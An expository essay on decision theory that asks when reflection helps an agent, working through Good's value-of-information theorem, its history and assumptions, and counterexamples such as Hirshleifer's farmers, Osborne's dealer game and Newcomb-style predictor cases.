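# When reflection helps an agent achieve its aims: information, reasoning and the choice of goals

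## What is claimed about reflection, and the terms needed to test it

In decision theory and ethics, reflection means examining one's own beliefs, reasoning or goals, usually in the hope of acting better afterwards. Most people think well of it. Some writers on the long-term future propose a "Long Reflection", a period after humanity has made itself safe in which people would take their time deciding which future is best before committing to one.

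Somebody can doubt that proposal and still accept part of the case for reflection. A person who judges acts by their consequences wants certain outcomes, and better beliefs help her bring them about, so she has a reason to learn more and think more carefully. She can also see the point of some philosophical work, such as comparing two possible outcomes in detail to decide which is better. The doubt is about a broader and vaguer kind of reflection, such as asking whether one really values happiness or whether the suffering of animals should trouble one at all. People who recommend this kind of reflection rarely say what doing it well would involve, and a sceptic may suspect that any procedure for it would be partly arbitrary.

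Epistemic reflection means learning more facts, or scrutinising one's own reasoning, without changing one's goals. The claim is that it is good for a consequentialist because it helps her get what she wants. It is unclear whether reflection on goals has any comparable justification, or even an agreed meaning.

A theorem about free information supports a version of the claim that reflection helps an agent achieve its aims, but the theorem has conditions that some ordinary situations don't meet. So although the claim sounds obvious, it needs testing, which takes a few distinctions and a little arithmetic.

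### What a donor might do before giving

Suppose a donor has £1,000 to give away and wants to keep children healthy. She is considering two charities. An established one delivers a treatment that doctors understand well. A new one runs an untried programme that might do twice as much good, or none.

She could learn some facts, for example by asking the new charity for its pilot results or finding out how many children in the region already get the treatment from the government. This would improve her picture of the world without changing her aim.

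She could also check her reasoning. Perhaps she calculated the cost per child by dividing the budget by the number of children enrolled, although half of them never attended and the attendance figure was already in her notes. Correcting the calculation may change her mind about where to give, even though she has received no new information from outside.

Or she could ask what to care about, such as whether children's health should be the aim at all. Farm animals or people not yet born may have as strong a claim on her money. Maybe she cares less about the total amount of illness than about who gets left out. A donor could know everything about both charities, do every sum correctly, and still not know which aim to choose.

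This last activity is reflection on goals. It needs a more careful description because much of what people call a change of values is not one. The donor wants the treatment delivered because it prevents illness, and she may want to prevent illness because it makes children suffer. The treatment has instrumental value for her, meaning that she values it for what it helps bring about. This chain of reasons ends at a final goal, which she wants for its own sake.

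Suppose she reads that fish feel pain and moves her money to fish welfare. If her final goal was always to reduce suffering, she has learned a fact about where suffering occurs, and the claim about epistemic reflection applies. If she used to care only about human suffering and now also cares about fish, her final goal has changed, and the claim so far gives her no reason to welcome the change. A bystander may not be able to tell the two cases apart, and I suspect the donor often can't either.

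### Two senses of "consequentialist"

In ethics, consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences, and consequentialists usually count everyone's good, not just their own. Decision theory needs a wider notion, in which a consequentialist agent chooses acts by how good it expects their outcomes to be, whatever it counts as good.

A burglar who picks the house with the most silver and the fewest locks is a consequentialist agent. Learning about burglar alarms is good for him in the only sense the claim requires, because it serves his ends, even if it harms his neighbours.

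An agent of this kind also doesn't have to be selfish. Briggs (2014), in *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the examples of someone who prefers giving to charity over lavish dinners and a parent who would rather die than let his child die. Briggs also reports the economist Amartya Sen's suggestion that representing one person takes several rankings: one for her narrow self-interest, one for her self-interest when it includes sympathy for others, and one for the commitments that may require her to act against both. If Sen is right, "what she wants" is ambiguous even before she starts to reflect.

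The two senses matter because the claim is about getting what one wants. Consequentialists want the best outcome, and they may be wrong about which outcome that is. A consequentialist donor with excellent information could pursue a mistaken idea of the good and make things worse. If goals can be right or wrong, she has an obvious motive to examine hers, one that the burglar lacks.

### Expected utility, with the donor's numbers

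Three ingredients make up a decision in Briggs's account. There are acts, which the agent can choose between. There are states, which lie outside her control and affect how things turn out. And there are outcomes, which are what she cares about for their own sake. A credence is her degree of belief that some state obtains, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is by her standards. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by how likely the outcome is if she performs the act:

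EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

According to the theory, an agent should choose the act for which this number is highest. Briggs gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The same figures apply to the donor, who has a credence of 0.4 that the new programme works.

| | Programme works (0.4) | Programme fails (0.6) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give to the established charity | 5 | 5 | 5 |
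| Give to the new charity | 10 | 0 | 4 |

The second row comes to 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, so she should give to the established charity.

Briggs then changes the utilities but keeps the credences the same. The best outcome is now worth 8, the middle one 4 and the worst 2. The established charity scores 4, and the new one scores 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4. The recommendation therefore switches to the new charity, although the ranking of the outcomes hasn't changed.

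The spacing between the outcomes changed. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the middle outcome's relative position on the scale matters. In the first set of numbers, the safe result lies halfway between the worst and the best, so a gamble needs a better than one-half chance of success to beat it. In the second set, the safe result lies a third of the way up, so a chance of 0.4 is enough.

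A donor with the first set of utilities and a donor with the second agree about the chances and about which outcomes are better than which. Whether either is mistaken depends on what utility measures, a question on which Briggs records a long disagreement. Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick took it to be pleasure or happiness. Most contemporary decision theorists take it to be preference. On that view, the utilities only measure how strongly each donor wants each outcome, and neither set is more correct than the other. The philosopher John Broome takes utility to measure how good outcomes objectively are, which would mean that at least one donor is wrong about how much better some outcomes are than others.

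Decision theory isn't meant to settle the matter. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, describe it as "a minimal account of rationality", which concerns whether an agent's attitudes fit together and leaves aside which desires are appropriate. The encyclopedia's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on the rivals to expected utility theory, calls expected utility the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, meaning rationality in the choice of means. It also lists four standing challenges to the theory, which come from infinite value, goods that are hard to compare, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Some of these matter a good deal to whether learning benefits an agent.

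Decision theorists also disagree about how to read "given A" in the formula. Evidential decision theorists read it as the probability of the outcome conditional on the act, so an act can count as evidence of how things already stand. Causal decision theorists count only what the act would bring about. The donor can ignore this dispute because her cheque neither affects whether the programme works nor gives her any evidence about it, and in such cases the two readings agree.

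### Whose probabilities, and how they change

The weights in the donor's table are her own credences, so "the expected utility of giving to the new charity" strictly means its expected utility given those credences. The essay *Whose expected value?* criticizes effective altruists, who try to give where their money does most good, for often talking about "the" expected value of a project as though it were a feature of the world. On the usual Bayesian account, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief, expected value depends on whose beliefs are used. As a remedy, the essay proposes the principle that a person's beliefs should match what she expects an ideal version of herself would believe.

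The claim that learning will help the donor is a forecast based on her current credences, so it doesn't guarantee that things will in fact go better. A truthful pilot report can mislead her, because bad programmes sometimes get good pilot results by luck.

The standard view is that she should update her credences by conditionalization when she reads the report. This means that when she learns something, her new credence in any claim should equal her earlier credence in that claim conditional on what she learned. Suppose that before she opens the report, her credences are as follows.

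| | Pilot went well | Pilot went badly |
|---|---|---|
| Programme works | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Programme fails | 0.12 | 0.48 |

The top row still adds up to 0.4. Her credence that the pilot went well is 0.36 + 0.12 = 0.48, so her credence that the programme works, conditional on a good pilot, is 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75. If she reads that the pilot went well, her credence that the programme works rises from 0.4 to 0.75. With the first set of utilities, the new charity's expected utility rises to 7.5, and she switches her gift. If she reads that the pilot went badly, her credence drops to about 0.08, and the established charity still has the higher expected utility. Learning facts leaves her goals alone in the sense that her utilities stay fixed throughout, but a fact can still be useful because it can change what she does.

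Conditionalization can't help the donor who forgot the attendance figure in her own notes. The standard theory describes an agent whose credences are already coherent and who never miscalculates, so that agent gains nothing by checking its reasoning. Real agents clearly do benefit from checking. Although learning and checking both count as epistemic reflection, we can't simply use the mathematical argument for learning to justify checking. That requires a model in which thinking takes time and can go wrong.

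### Truth as a means

Some people value knowledge even when it has no use. Briggs lists knowledge with pleasure, friendship and health among the things that somebody might regard as worth having for their own sake. No theorem is needed to show that an agent with this preference has a reason to learn. Decision theory can represent the preference by adding some utility to every outcome in which the agent knows more. But then it is true almost by definition that learning serves the agent's aims, whether or not knowledge helps with anything else. The interesting question is whether knowledge is useful for the agent's other aims, so from here on no utility is added for knowledge itself.

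In *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity*, McGrath discusses Hilary Kornblith's argument that even an agent with no desire for truth has reason to follow norms of belief that aim at truth. The argument applies to every agent that uses its beliefs to weigh benefits against drawbacks. Whether such an agent wants money, revenge or healthy children, it will weigh them badly if its beliefs are false.

Kornblith's argument is a good explanation of why the claim should cover the burglar as well as the donor. It is weaker than it may look, though, because an agent can have every reason to form its beliefs by reliable methods without having any reason to acquire a particular belief. The donor, for example, loses nothing by not knowing the birthdays of the new charity's trustees. The argument covers how to form the beliefs one is going to rely on, but not when to seek more of them or when to stop thinking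 and act.

The argument also doesn't obviously extend to goals. False beliefs about the charities will tend to spoil the donor's calculation whatever she wants. But she measures benefits by what she wants, and the argument doesn't show that she would calculate better if she wanted something else. If she came to care only about fish, she might consider the gift she then made an improvement, even though it might look like a waste to her now.

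So we need to find out what must be true of an agent and its situation for learning and checking to serve its aims. We also need to find out whether those conditions still hold, or even make sense, when the agent is examining the aims themselves.

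## Why free information cannot lower expected utility

The donor can calculate the expected utility of reading the pilot report before she reads it. She has a credence of 0.48 that the pilot went well. If it did, she will switch to the new charity, which would have an expected utility of 7.5. Otherwise she will stay with the established one, which has an expected utility of 5. Reading first therefore has an expected utility of 0.48 × 7.5 + 0.52 × 5 = 6.2, compared with 5 for choosing at once.

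No other figures would make reading the worse plan for her. Information is free if it is true, takes no money, time or effort to get, and changes neither the available acts nor the value of their outcomes. Learning free information before choosing never has a lower expected utility than choosing now. Philosophers usually credit this result, the value-of-information theorem, to the statistician I. J. Good, though several people had it before him.

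### A race between two horses

Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* illustrates the theorem with a race between horse A and horse B. A bettor can back A, back B or stay out. She wins $1 if she backs the winner and loses $2 if she backs the loser, and she thinks each horse equally likely to win. Either bet is worth 1/2 × 1 − 1/2 × 2 = −1/2, so she does best to stay out, which is worth 0.

She can listen to an accurate weather forecast before deciding. She thinks rain and sunshine are equally likely, and she gives A a 3/4 chance of winning in the rain and B a 3/4 chance in the sun. Whatever the forecast, one of the bets will then be worth 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 2 = 1/4. So the expected value of her choice rises from 0 to 1/4.

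She may still lose, since the favoured horse has a one in four chance of coming second. The forecast is useful because it lets her bet differently in different weather. If she backed A whatever the forecast, her bet would be worth 1/4 in the rain and −5/4 in the sun, which averages to −1/2, the same as without the forecast.

### The proof

Let E stand for any of the things the agent might learn, p(E) for her present credence that she will learn it, and EU(A | E) for the expected utility of act A by the credences she would have afterwards. Then:

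Value of choosing now = max over A of EU(A)

Value of learning first = Σ over E of p(E) × [max over A of EU(A | E)]

The first is a maximum of averages, and the second is an average of maxima. We can see from the donor's figures why the second can't be smaller. Each entry below is the expected utility of a gift after a particular pilot result, multiplied by her credence in that result.

| | Pilot went well | Pilot went badly | Total |
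|---|---|---|---|
| Give to the established charity | 0.48 × 5 = 2.4 | 0.52 × 5 = 2.6 | 5 |
| Give to the new charity | 0.48 × 7.5 = 3.6 | 0.52 × 0.77 = 0.4 | 4 |

The totals are the expected utilities she began with. This is no accident, because an agent who conditionalizes only divides her existing credences among the possible results. The donor's credence in a good pilot, multiplied by the credence she would then have that the programme works, is 0.48 × 0.75 = 0.36, which is the credence she already had in both together. So for every act:

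EU(A) = Σ over E of p(E) × EU(A | E)

If she chooses now, she has to take a whole row, and the better row totals 5. If she learns first, she can take the largest entry in each column, here 3.6 and 2.6. The largest entry in a column can't be smaller than the best row's entry in that column, so the sum of the largest entries can't be smaller than the best row's total. This proof works for any finite number of acts and results.

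*The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954) gives the reason: "the person is free to ignore the observation." Anything she could do now she can also do after learning, so learning adds to her possible plans without removing any.

The two values can be equal. Suppose the donor can get only a short reference from a visitor to the new programme. She thinks the reference would be favourable with probability 0.8 if the programme works and 0.6 if it doesn't. A favourable reference would raise her credence that it works from 0.4 to 0.47, but the new charity becomes the better choice only above 0.5. The reference would change her credence, but she would still give to the established charity, so it is worth nothing to her. The gain is strictly positive only if she has some credence that she will learn something that makes another choice better than her present one.

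Neth splits the principle in two. A rational agent may always accept free information before deciding, and she must accept it if it is relevant to the decision. A consequentialist who turns down free but irrelevant information therefore makes no mistake.

Another argument for the theorem starts from a principle of Savage's. If a businessman would buy a property knowing that the Democrat will win the next election, and would also buy it knowing that the Republican will, he should buy it without knowing who will win. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, applies this reasoning to learning itself. Whatever the donor reads in the report, she will then think her choice at least as good as the one she would have made without reading it. Since she would be content to have read the report whatever it contained, she should be content to read it now.

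### From Ramsey's note to Good's theorem

The theorem grew out of a puzzle about evidence, which Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces to C. D. Broad in 1914 and John Maynard Keynes in 1921. Keynes thought of a probability as a relation between a hypothesis and a body of evidence. On that view, a horse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given that fact and many more, and both are correct. Keynes found it "highly perplexing" why anyone should then base a bet on the second probability rather than the first.

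Ramsey (1990), in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, answered it in two manuscript pages written in the 1920s and published sixty years after his death. His argument depends on the shape of a curve that plots the value of choosing now against the agent's credence. For the donor, that value is the larger of 5 and ten times her credence that the programme works, so her curve is flat at 5 up to a credence of 0.5 and then rises. The pilot report will move her credence from 0.4 either to 0.75 or to about 0.08. At her present credence of 0.4, a straight line between those two points on the curve has a height of 6.2, while the curve has a height of 5. The difference, 1.2, is the value of the report.

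Ramsey considered acts that can vary by degrees, such as how much to give, and proved that the expected utility of the best act, plotted against the agent's credence, then curves upwards everywhere. Getting free evidence before acting therefore raises expected utility unless the evidence leaves the agent's credence unchanged. Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that Ramsey could have stopped at evidence that settles the relevant question. Ramsey also covered evidence that only changes the probabilities of the possible answers, which is the kind people usually get.

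Janina Hosiasson, a logician from Warsaw, published an argument of the same kind in 1931. She compared two people who bet repeatedly on the same sort of event, one of whom knows more about each case. Torsell explains her idea with coins from a bag, where red coins land heads 80 per cent of the time, blue ones 30 per cent, and the average coin is fair. Suppose each person bets £1 at even odds on each of 100 flips, 40 of them with red coins. Someone who can't see the colours expects to break even. Someone who can see them bets on heads for red and tails for blue. If the frequencies hold, that person wins 32 of the 40 red flips and 42 of the 60 blue ones, and finishes £48 ahead.

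Hosiasson's first argument assumed that the frequencies hold, so its conclusion was about what the bettor actually wins. Her second argument compared only the expected gains, but it kept an assumption about how often each description would apply, which Torsell thinks she didn't need. It is a little unclear how much credit she should get, because Pettigrew says she proved a more general result than Good's, while on Torsell's reconstruction she used the same inequality as Good, but for one highly structured betting problem.

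In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) considered which of two experiments is more informative, rather than whether to learn at all. He defined one experiment as more informative than another if it lets a statistician do at least as well in every decision problem, whichever hypothesis is true. He proved that this holds whenever someone with the result of the first experiment could imitate the second by adding randomness. For instance, an assistant might read the pilot report and tell the donor its verdict, except that one time in ten he tosses a coin instead. The report is then more informative than the assistant for anyone, whatever their aims or prior beliefs.

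In 1951 Blackwell proved the converse, that a more informative experiment can always imitate a less informative one in this way, but only for two hypotheses. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, reported that Sherman and Stein had since proved it for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and he extended the result to experiments without that limit on outcomes. In many pairs of experiments, neither can imitate the other, and which one a person should prefer then depends on the decision she faces.

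Savage had proved the result by 1954 as part of a complete theory of rational choice. The mathematics in Good's three-page note of 1967 was therefore not new, and Good acknowledged some of his predecessors. He was replying to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had revived the old puzzle ten years earlier. Good's contribution was to argue that anyone who accepts the principle of maximising expected utility has a reason to follow Rudolf Carnap's rule that we should use all the evidence we have when we calculate probabilities.

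An obvious objection is that the proof concerns evidence one could gather, while Carnap's rule concerns evidence one already has. According to Torsell, Good replied that consulting one's own records is itself an observation. By that reasoning, the donor who looks up the attendance figure in her notes is making an observation, although the theorem still doesn't cover her recalculation. Graves (1989) reads Good as concerned with evidence the agent already possesses, and treats gathering new evidence as a further problem.

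### Better in expectation, by one's own lights

Learning a true fact can leave someone worse off even if he draws the right conclusion from it. Pettigrew gives the example of someone who thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely and is deciding whether to go out. Staying in is worth 8. Going out is worth 14 in the sun, 6 in the wind and 1 in the rain, which averages 7, so he plans to stay in. Then he learns that it is either sunny or windy. Going out is now worth 10 on average, so he goes out. But it is windy, and he gets 6 instead of the 8 he would have got by staying in.

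It was still reasonable for him to find out whether it was raining. Before he knew, he had two chances in three of a walk worth 10 and one chance in three of staying in for 8, an expected utility of about 9.3. That average already included the case in which the information misled him, and the helpful cases outweighed it.

The average uses his own credences, and the theorem doesn't require them to be sensible. A bettor who has mixed up the two horses, so that A is in fact the one that runs badly in the rain, will correctly calculate from her beliefs that the forecast is worth 1/4 to her. She will then bet on the wrong horse whatever the weather, at a true expected loss of 5/4.

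For the same reason, the theorem doesn't tell us whether to inform other people. Suppose a friend can see that it is windy but can tell the man only that it isn't raining. She expects this to send him out into the wind, so she would rather keep quiet. Neth credits a 1974 paper by Good with the general point that the argument fails when one person decides whether another should learn more before acting. The proof uses the same credences and utilities both to pick the largest entry in each column and to add those entries up. If one person picks the entries and another adds them, the largest entries in the first person's table may be small in the second's. The burglar's neighbours, for example, share his beliefs about alarms but not his aims, so they have good reason to keep him ignorant.

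### What to pay, and when to stop

Most information costs something. As Neth remarks, nobody thinks that we have to read every review before buying a vacuum cleaner, or that a driver should think for long when the light turns red. Savage measures these costs in utility, whether they are money, trouble or danger to life. A cost can be negative, as it is for a cook who likes tasting the broth. The agent should choose the observation that maximizes the value of choosing afterwards minus the expected cost, and observing nothing is one of the options.

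Savage explained some refusals to learn by arguing that information isn't free if knowing it would hurt. A patient who already has the best possible care may prefer not to find out whether his illness is fatal, because knowing would spoil the life he has left. Savage thought that such a refusal could be rational, but he admitted that the explanation may seem forced. One could excuse any refusal to learn by inventing a painful feeling to go with it, so the explanation is convincing only if there is some other sign that the knowledge would hurt.

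The donor can calculate the most she should be willing to pay for information without knowing anything about its source. Pettigrew sets out a stronger form of the theorem, by which a more detailed answer is always worth at least as much as a less detailed one. So no information can be worth more to her than knowing for certain whether the programme works. With that knowledge she would give to the new charity if the programme works and to the established one if it doesn't, which is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7. Perfect information is therefore worth 7 − 5 = 2 to her, and the pilot report, at 1.2, is worth a little over half as much. For the bettor at the races, knowing the winner would be worth $1, four times the value of the forecast.

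To express this in pounds, suppose she pays the fee out of her £1,000 and the good she does is proportional to what remains. Perfect information raises the value of a £1,000 gift from 5 units to 7, so she breaks even if she spends 2/7 of the money, or about £286, on the information. For the pilot report, the figure is about £194. Valuing the 2-unit gain at the established charity's rate of 5 units per £1,000 would give £400, which is too high because the fee also shrinks the gift she makes after learning. Savage warned that subtracting a fixed cost is only an approximation when the cost affects some acts more than others.

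An agent should stop inquiring when no plan for continuing is worth its expected cost, so it has to compare whole plans of inquiry, including the points at which each would end. Stopping as soon as the next piece of information is worth less than it costs can be too early. One reference about the new programme was worth nothing to the donor, because even a favourable one left her credence at 0.47. Two favourable references from independent visitors would raise it to 0.54, and she would switch. The chance of two favourable references is 0.472, and the plan of getting both is worth 0.2 before costs. If each reference costs 0.05, she should ask for the first, and ask for the second only if the first is favourable. The first has a 0.68 chance of being favourable, so her expected cost is 0.05 + 0.68 × 0.05 = 0.084, which leaves her 0.116 better off.

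A similar problem arises when information is free. Skyrms imagines an agent who can always get another free fact and put off the decision a little longer. If she accepts every offer, she never acts. The theorem compares choosing now with choosing later, so it doesn't cover an agent who never chooses, even though each step looks like a case of it.

### The assumptions

The proof is short because it takes a good deal for granted.

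1. **Learning affects neither the states nor the payoffs.** Skyrms has an example from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry and makes sure that it is dry by lighting it. A predictor or an opponent who responds to what the agent learns can also break this assumption.

2. **The agent maximises expected utility with precise credences.** She must also be sure that she will go on doing so. Skyrms mentions a compulsive loser who updates perfectly on the evidence and then picks the worst act available, and evidence is no use to him.

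3. **She is certain that she will conditionalize.** Neth stresses the word "certain". An agent who will in fact update perfectly, but who has some credence that she won't, falls outside the theorem. Skyrms shows that a weaker condition is enough: on the supposition that she will come to have a credence of 0.7 in something, her credence in it now must be 0.7. In other words, she has to regard her later credences as better-informed versions of her present ones. This extends the theorem to experiences that she couldn't sum up in a sentence, and Graves had already extended it to evidence that makes a claim more probable without making it certain.

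4. **The possible pieces of evidence form a partition.** Exactly one of them is true, and she can tell which. Pettigrew shows what can happen otherwise. Take a dial with the numbers 1 to 4 in a circle, each equally likely, and an agent who learns only that the true number is a certain one or either of its neighbours. If the number is 1, she learns that it is 4, 1 or 2. She can bet on odd or on even, winning 4 if she is right and losing 6 if she is wrong. Before looking she declines both bets. After looking she thinks even twice as likely as odd, bets on even, and loses. The same happens, with odd and even exchanged where necessary, whatever the number is. Everything she learns is true and she conditionalizes on it, yet she is sure to lose 6. The possible pieces of evidence overlap, and she can't work backwards from the one she received. If she could, she would know the number, since each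 arises at only one position of the dial.

5. **Her utilities stay fixed.** The donor's table has one set of utilities, which she uses both to choose after reading and to judge now what that choice will be worth. If reading the report also changed what she wanted, she would pick the largest entry in each column by her new utilities, and by her present ones it might be the smallest. She would be in the same position as the friend who can see the wind, deciding whether to inform somebody whose choices she doesn't entirely trust.

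## When the act of learning changes the outcome

Savage's reason for the theorem was that a person can always ignore what she has observed, but ignoring an observation doesn't undo any harm done by making it. Costello can ignore the fact that the match was dry, but he has already burnt it. In real decisions, too, knowing a thing can spoil it, and other people respond to what someone knows or to what they expect her to find out.

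### Facts that spoil things

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz imagines a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who prefers the novel because she enjoys suspense. Before choosing, she can read a plot summary that names the villain. Suppose the novel is worth 10 to her if she doesn't know who the villain is and 3 if she does, and the biography is worth 6. If she chooses at once, she reads the novel and gets 10. If she reads the summary first, she switches to the biography and gets 6.

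The summary changes the value of an outcome, so it isn't free information and the theorem doesn't apply to it, although Schwarz calls this case a counterexample. We could also say that reading the novel in suspense is a different act from reading it without, and that the summary makes the better act unavailable. Either way, she can't restore the suspense by ignoring what she read.

Schwarz also offers a more troubling diagnosis, which is that the reader learns both who the villain is and that she now knows it. Her credence that she will enjoy the novel is high conditional on the butler's guilt and just as high conditional on the doctor's, because she would have enjoyed finding out about either. It drops only because she now knows. The proof assumed that her present credences are an average of her possible later ones, but that fails here because every possible summary lowers her credence that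 she will enjoy the novel. Schwarz adds that people who learn something by observation always learn more than the answer to their question. That seems right, but the extra information is harmless in most decisions. The donor who reads the pilot report also learns that she has read it, but the children's health doesn't depend on that.

Distressing information is often easier to handle, because the distress may not change how the acts rank, and the agent can then subtract it from the value of the information. If the pilot report contains photographs that the donor will find hard to forget, she should still read it as long as the distress takes away less than the 1.2 that the report is worth.

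Setting such cases aside as "not free" saves the theorem but makes it harder to use, because the agent has to predict how knowing a fact will affect her before she knows what the fact is.

### News that destroys insurance

Accurate public news can make everyone worse off in expectation, even if nobody minds hearing it. In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) showed this for people who trade with one another. For example, one of two farmers will harvest 100 sacks of corn and the other nothing, and each is equally likely to be the lucky one. Each farmer's utility is the square root of his income in sacks, so an extra sack matters less to him the more he has. If they agree to pool their harvests before learning who will be lucky, each gets 50 sacks for certain, a utility of about 7.1. If the news comes before they agree, the lucky farmer has no reason to pool, so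 beforehand each faces an even chance of a utility of 10 or 0, which averages 5.

Now suppose someone announces which crop will fail before the farmers make their agreement. The farmer with the good crop then has no reason to share, so each farmer's expected utility before the announcement is only 5, the same as he would get from a certain 25 sacks. Each would therefore give up to 25 of his 50 sacks to prevent the announcement. Hirshleifer concluded that a community of risk-averse people would likewise pay a well-informed outsider to keep quiet until they had traded.

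The news does no harm if the farmers have already signed their agreement. It may also do some good if they can act on it, for example by moving labour to the field that will do well. If the news comes before they sign, Hirshleifer says that we have to weigh this gain against the lost insurance. If the unlucky farmer still got nothing, the lucky one's harvest would have to double to 200 sacks to make up for the loss of the agreement.

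Neither farmer could restore the insurance by ignoring the announcement, because it depended on both of them being ignorant. A farmer who heard the news secretly would do better. He would agree to pool if his own crop was going to fail and make an excuse if it wasn't, which gives him an expected utility of about 8.5 and his neighbour about 3.5. A neighbour who guessed what he was doing would turn down any offer to pool, and both would be back to an expected utility of 5.

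Hirshleifer's figures show how far the private and public value of information can differ. Identical traders each have 100 units of corn now, expect either 200 next year, with probability 0.6, or 80, with probability 0.4, and can trade claims to corn in either event. A trader who alone knows which event is coming sells his claims to corn in the other event at the current price and buys more of the claims that will pay. This raises his expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21. If everybody knows, prices change at once and each trader ends up with the corn he started with, so expected utility stays at 9.54. The traders all face the same risk, so there is no insurance for the information to destroy, but each has a reason to spend resources on information that is useless to them as a group.

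Disagreement can increase the waste. Hirshleifer imagines a horse race that costs $100 to run, although knowing which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. Several owners may still jointly pay for it. Each is convinced that his own horse will win, so he expects to profit from the bets and is right to pay given his credences, even though most of the owners are wrong about their horses.

### A dealer who would rather not know

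In a game, a player can lose by learning something if the other players know that he has learned it. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes an example due to the game theorist Martin Osborne, which we can retell with a car dealer and a customer. The customer can trust the dealer or play safe. The dealer can sell honestly or try one of two tricks. One trick will work and the other will earn him nothing, and at first both people think each trick is equally likely to be the one that works. Here is one possible set of payoffs for Osborne's game, with the customer's listed first:

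| | Honest sale | Trick that works | Trick that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer trusts him | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Customer plays safe | 1, 2/3 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

If the dealer doesn't know which trick works, he does better by selling honestly, whether the customer is trusting or cautious. Against a trusting customer, an honest sale is worth 2 to him and either trick is worth 1.5 on average. Against a cautious customer, an honest sale is worth 2/3 and a trick is worth 0.5. The customer can work out that he will sell honestly, so she trusts him, and both get 2.

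If he finds out which trick works, that trick is better for him than an honest sale, again whatever she does. If she knows that he has found out, she plays safe and he gets 1. He would have done better to refuse the information. Promising to ignore the information wouldn't help, because once she trusted him he would gain by breaking the promise.

Liu, in *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games*, adds a version in which the informed player's opponent wrongly believes that he is still ignorant. The customer then trusts the dealer, and he uses the working trick and gets 3. We can separate what he knows from what she thinks he knows:

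| Dealer's payoff | She thinks he doesn't know | She thinks he knows |
|---|---|---|
| He doesn't know | 2 | 2/3 |
| He knows | 3 | 1 |

Knowing is better for him in both columns of the table. The theorem holds as long as the customer's belief about whether he knows stays the same, which it does if he learns in secret. Learning openly moves him from the top left of the table to the bottom right. He doesn't need complete secrecy, because the customer will trust him as long as she thinks the probability that he knows is below a half. Trusting him is worth 2 to her if he is ignorant and nothing if he knows, while playing safe is worth 1.

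A player can also lose by seeing what a rival has done. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) gives the example of two manufacturers who make the same good at the same cost. Suppose the cost is zero and the price is 12 minus their combined output. If they choose their outputs at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If the second can see the first's output before choosing, the first makes 6, knowing that the second's best response is to make 3. The first then earns 18 and the second 9. The second would earn more if he couldn't see the first's output and the first knew this, much as a person might gain from visibly having different goals.

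### Newcomb's problem and the offer to look

Learning can also lower expected utility when somebody has predicted the agent's behaviour, but whether it does depends on which of two rival theories of choice we use. In Newcomb's problem, a player sees $1,000 in a transparent box next to an opaque one. She can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that one, and nothing if he expected her to take both. Suppose he is right nine times in ten, whichever choice people make.

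For evidential decision theorists, who treat her choice as evidence of what the predictor did, taking one box is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and taking both is worth 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000, so she should take one. Causal decision theorists reply that her choice can't move money that is already there. Whatever the opaque box contains, she gets $1,000 more by taking both. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2023), in *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism*, expresses the difference in two formulas. Let K stand for each way things might be that her acts can't influence, such as the opaque box being full or empty:

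Evidential value of A = Σ over K of p(K given A) × U(A and K)

Causal value of A = Σ over K of p(K) × U(A and K)

In what Schwarz calls Newcomb Revelation, the player may look into the opaque box before she chooses. The predictor knew that she would get this offer and took her response into account. If an evidential decision theorist looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000 and $1,000 is more than nothing. But 90% of people who take both boxes find the opaque one empty, so looking is worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000 to her. She should instead take only the opaque box without looking, which is worth $900,000. A causal decision theorist would take both boxes whether or not he looked, so looking neither helps nor harms him.

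Schwarz uses this case to criticize the theorem's formula for the value of learning, which weights each possible observation by the agent's present credence that she will make it. If she is sure that she will refuse to look and take one box, her present credence that the box is full is 0.9. The formula then values looking at 0.9 × $1,001,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $901,000, almost nine times the correct value. It should instead use the probability that the box is full given that she looks.

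### Rain, and the attempt to repair the theorem

Causal decision theorists sometimes have to refuse free information too. In Schwarz's case Rain, an agent has to choose between a black box and a white box, but may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has already filled the boxes. If he expected her to look, he put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white. If he expected her not to look, he put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black. She thinks the two predictions are equally likely.

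| | Predictor expected her to look | Predictor expected her not to look | Expected payoff now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | $1 | $0 | $0.50 |
| White box | $0 | $2 | $1 |

If she doesn't look, she takes the white box, which is worth $1 by her present credences. If she looks, she will conclude that the predictor expected her to, and she will take the black box. Since looking can't change what is in the boxes, a causal decision theorist evaluates that plan by her present credences, which make the black box worth only $0.50. So she should refuse to look. The weather has nothing to do with the money, and she would change her choice because she had observed herself looking.

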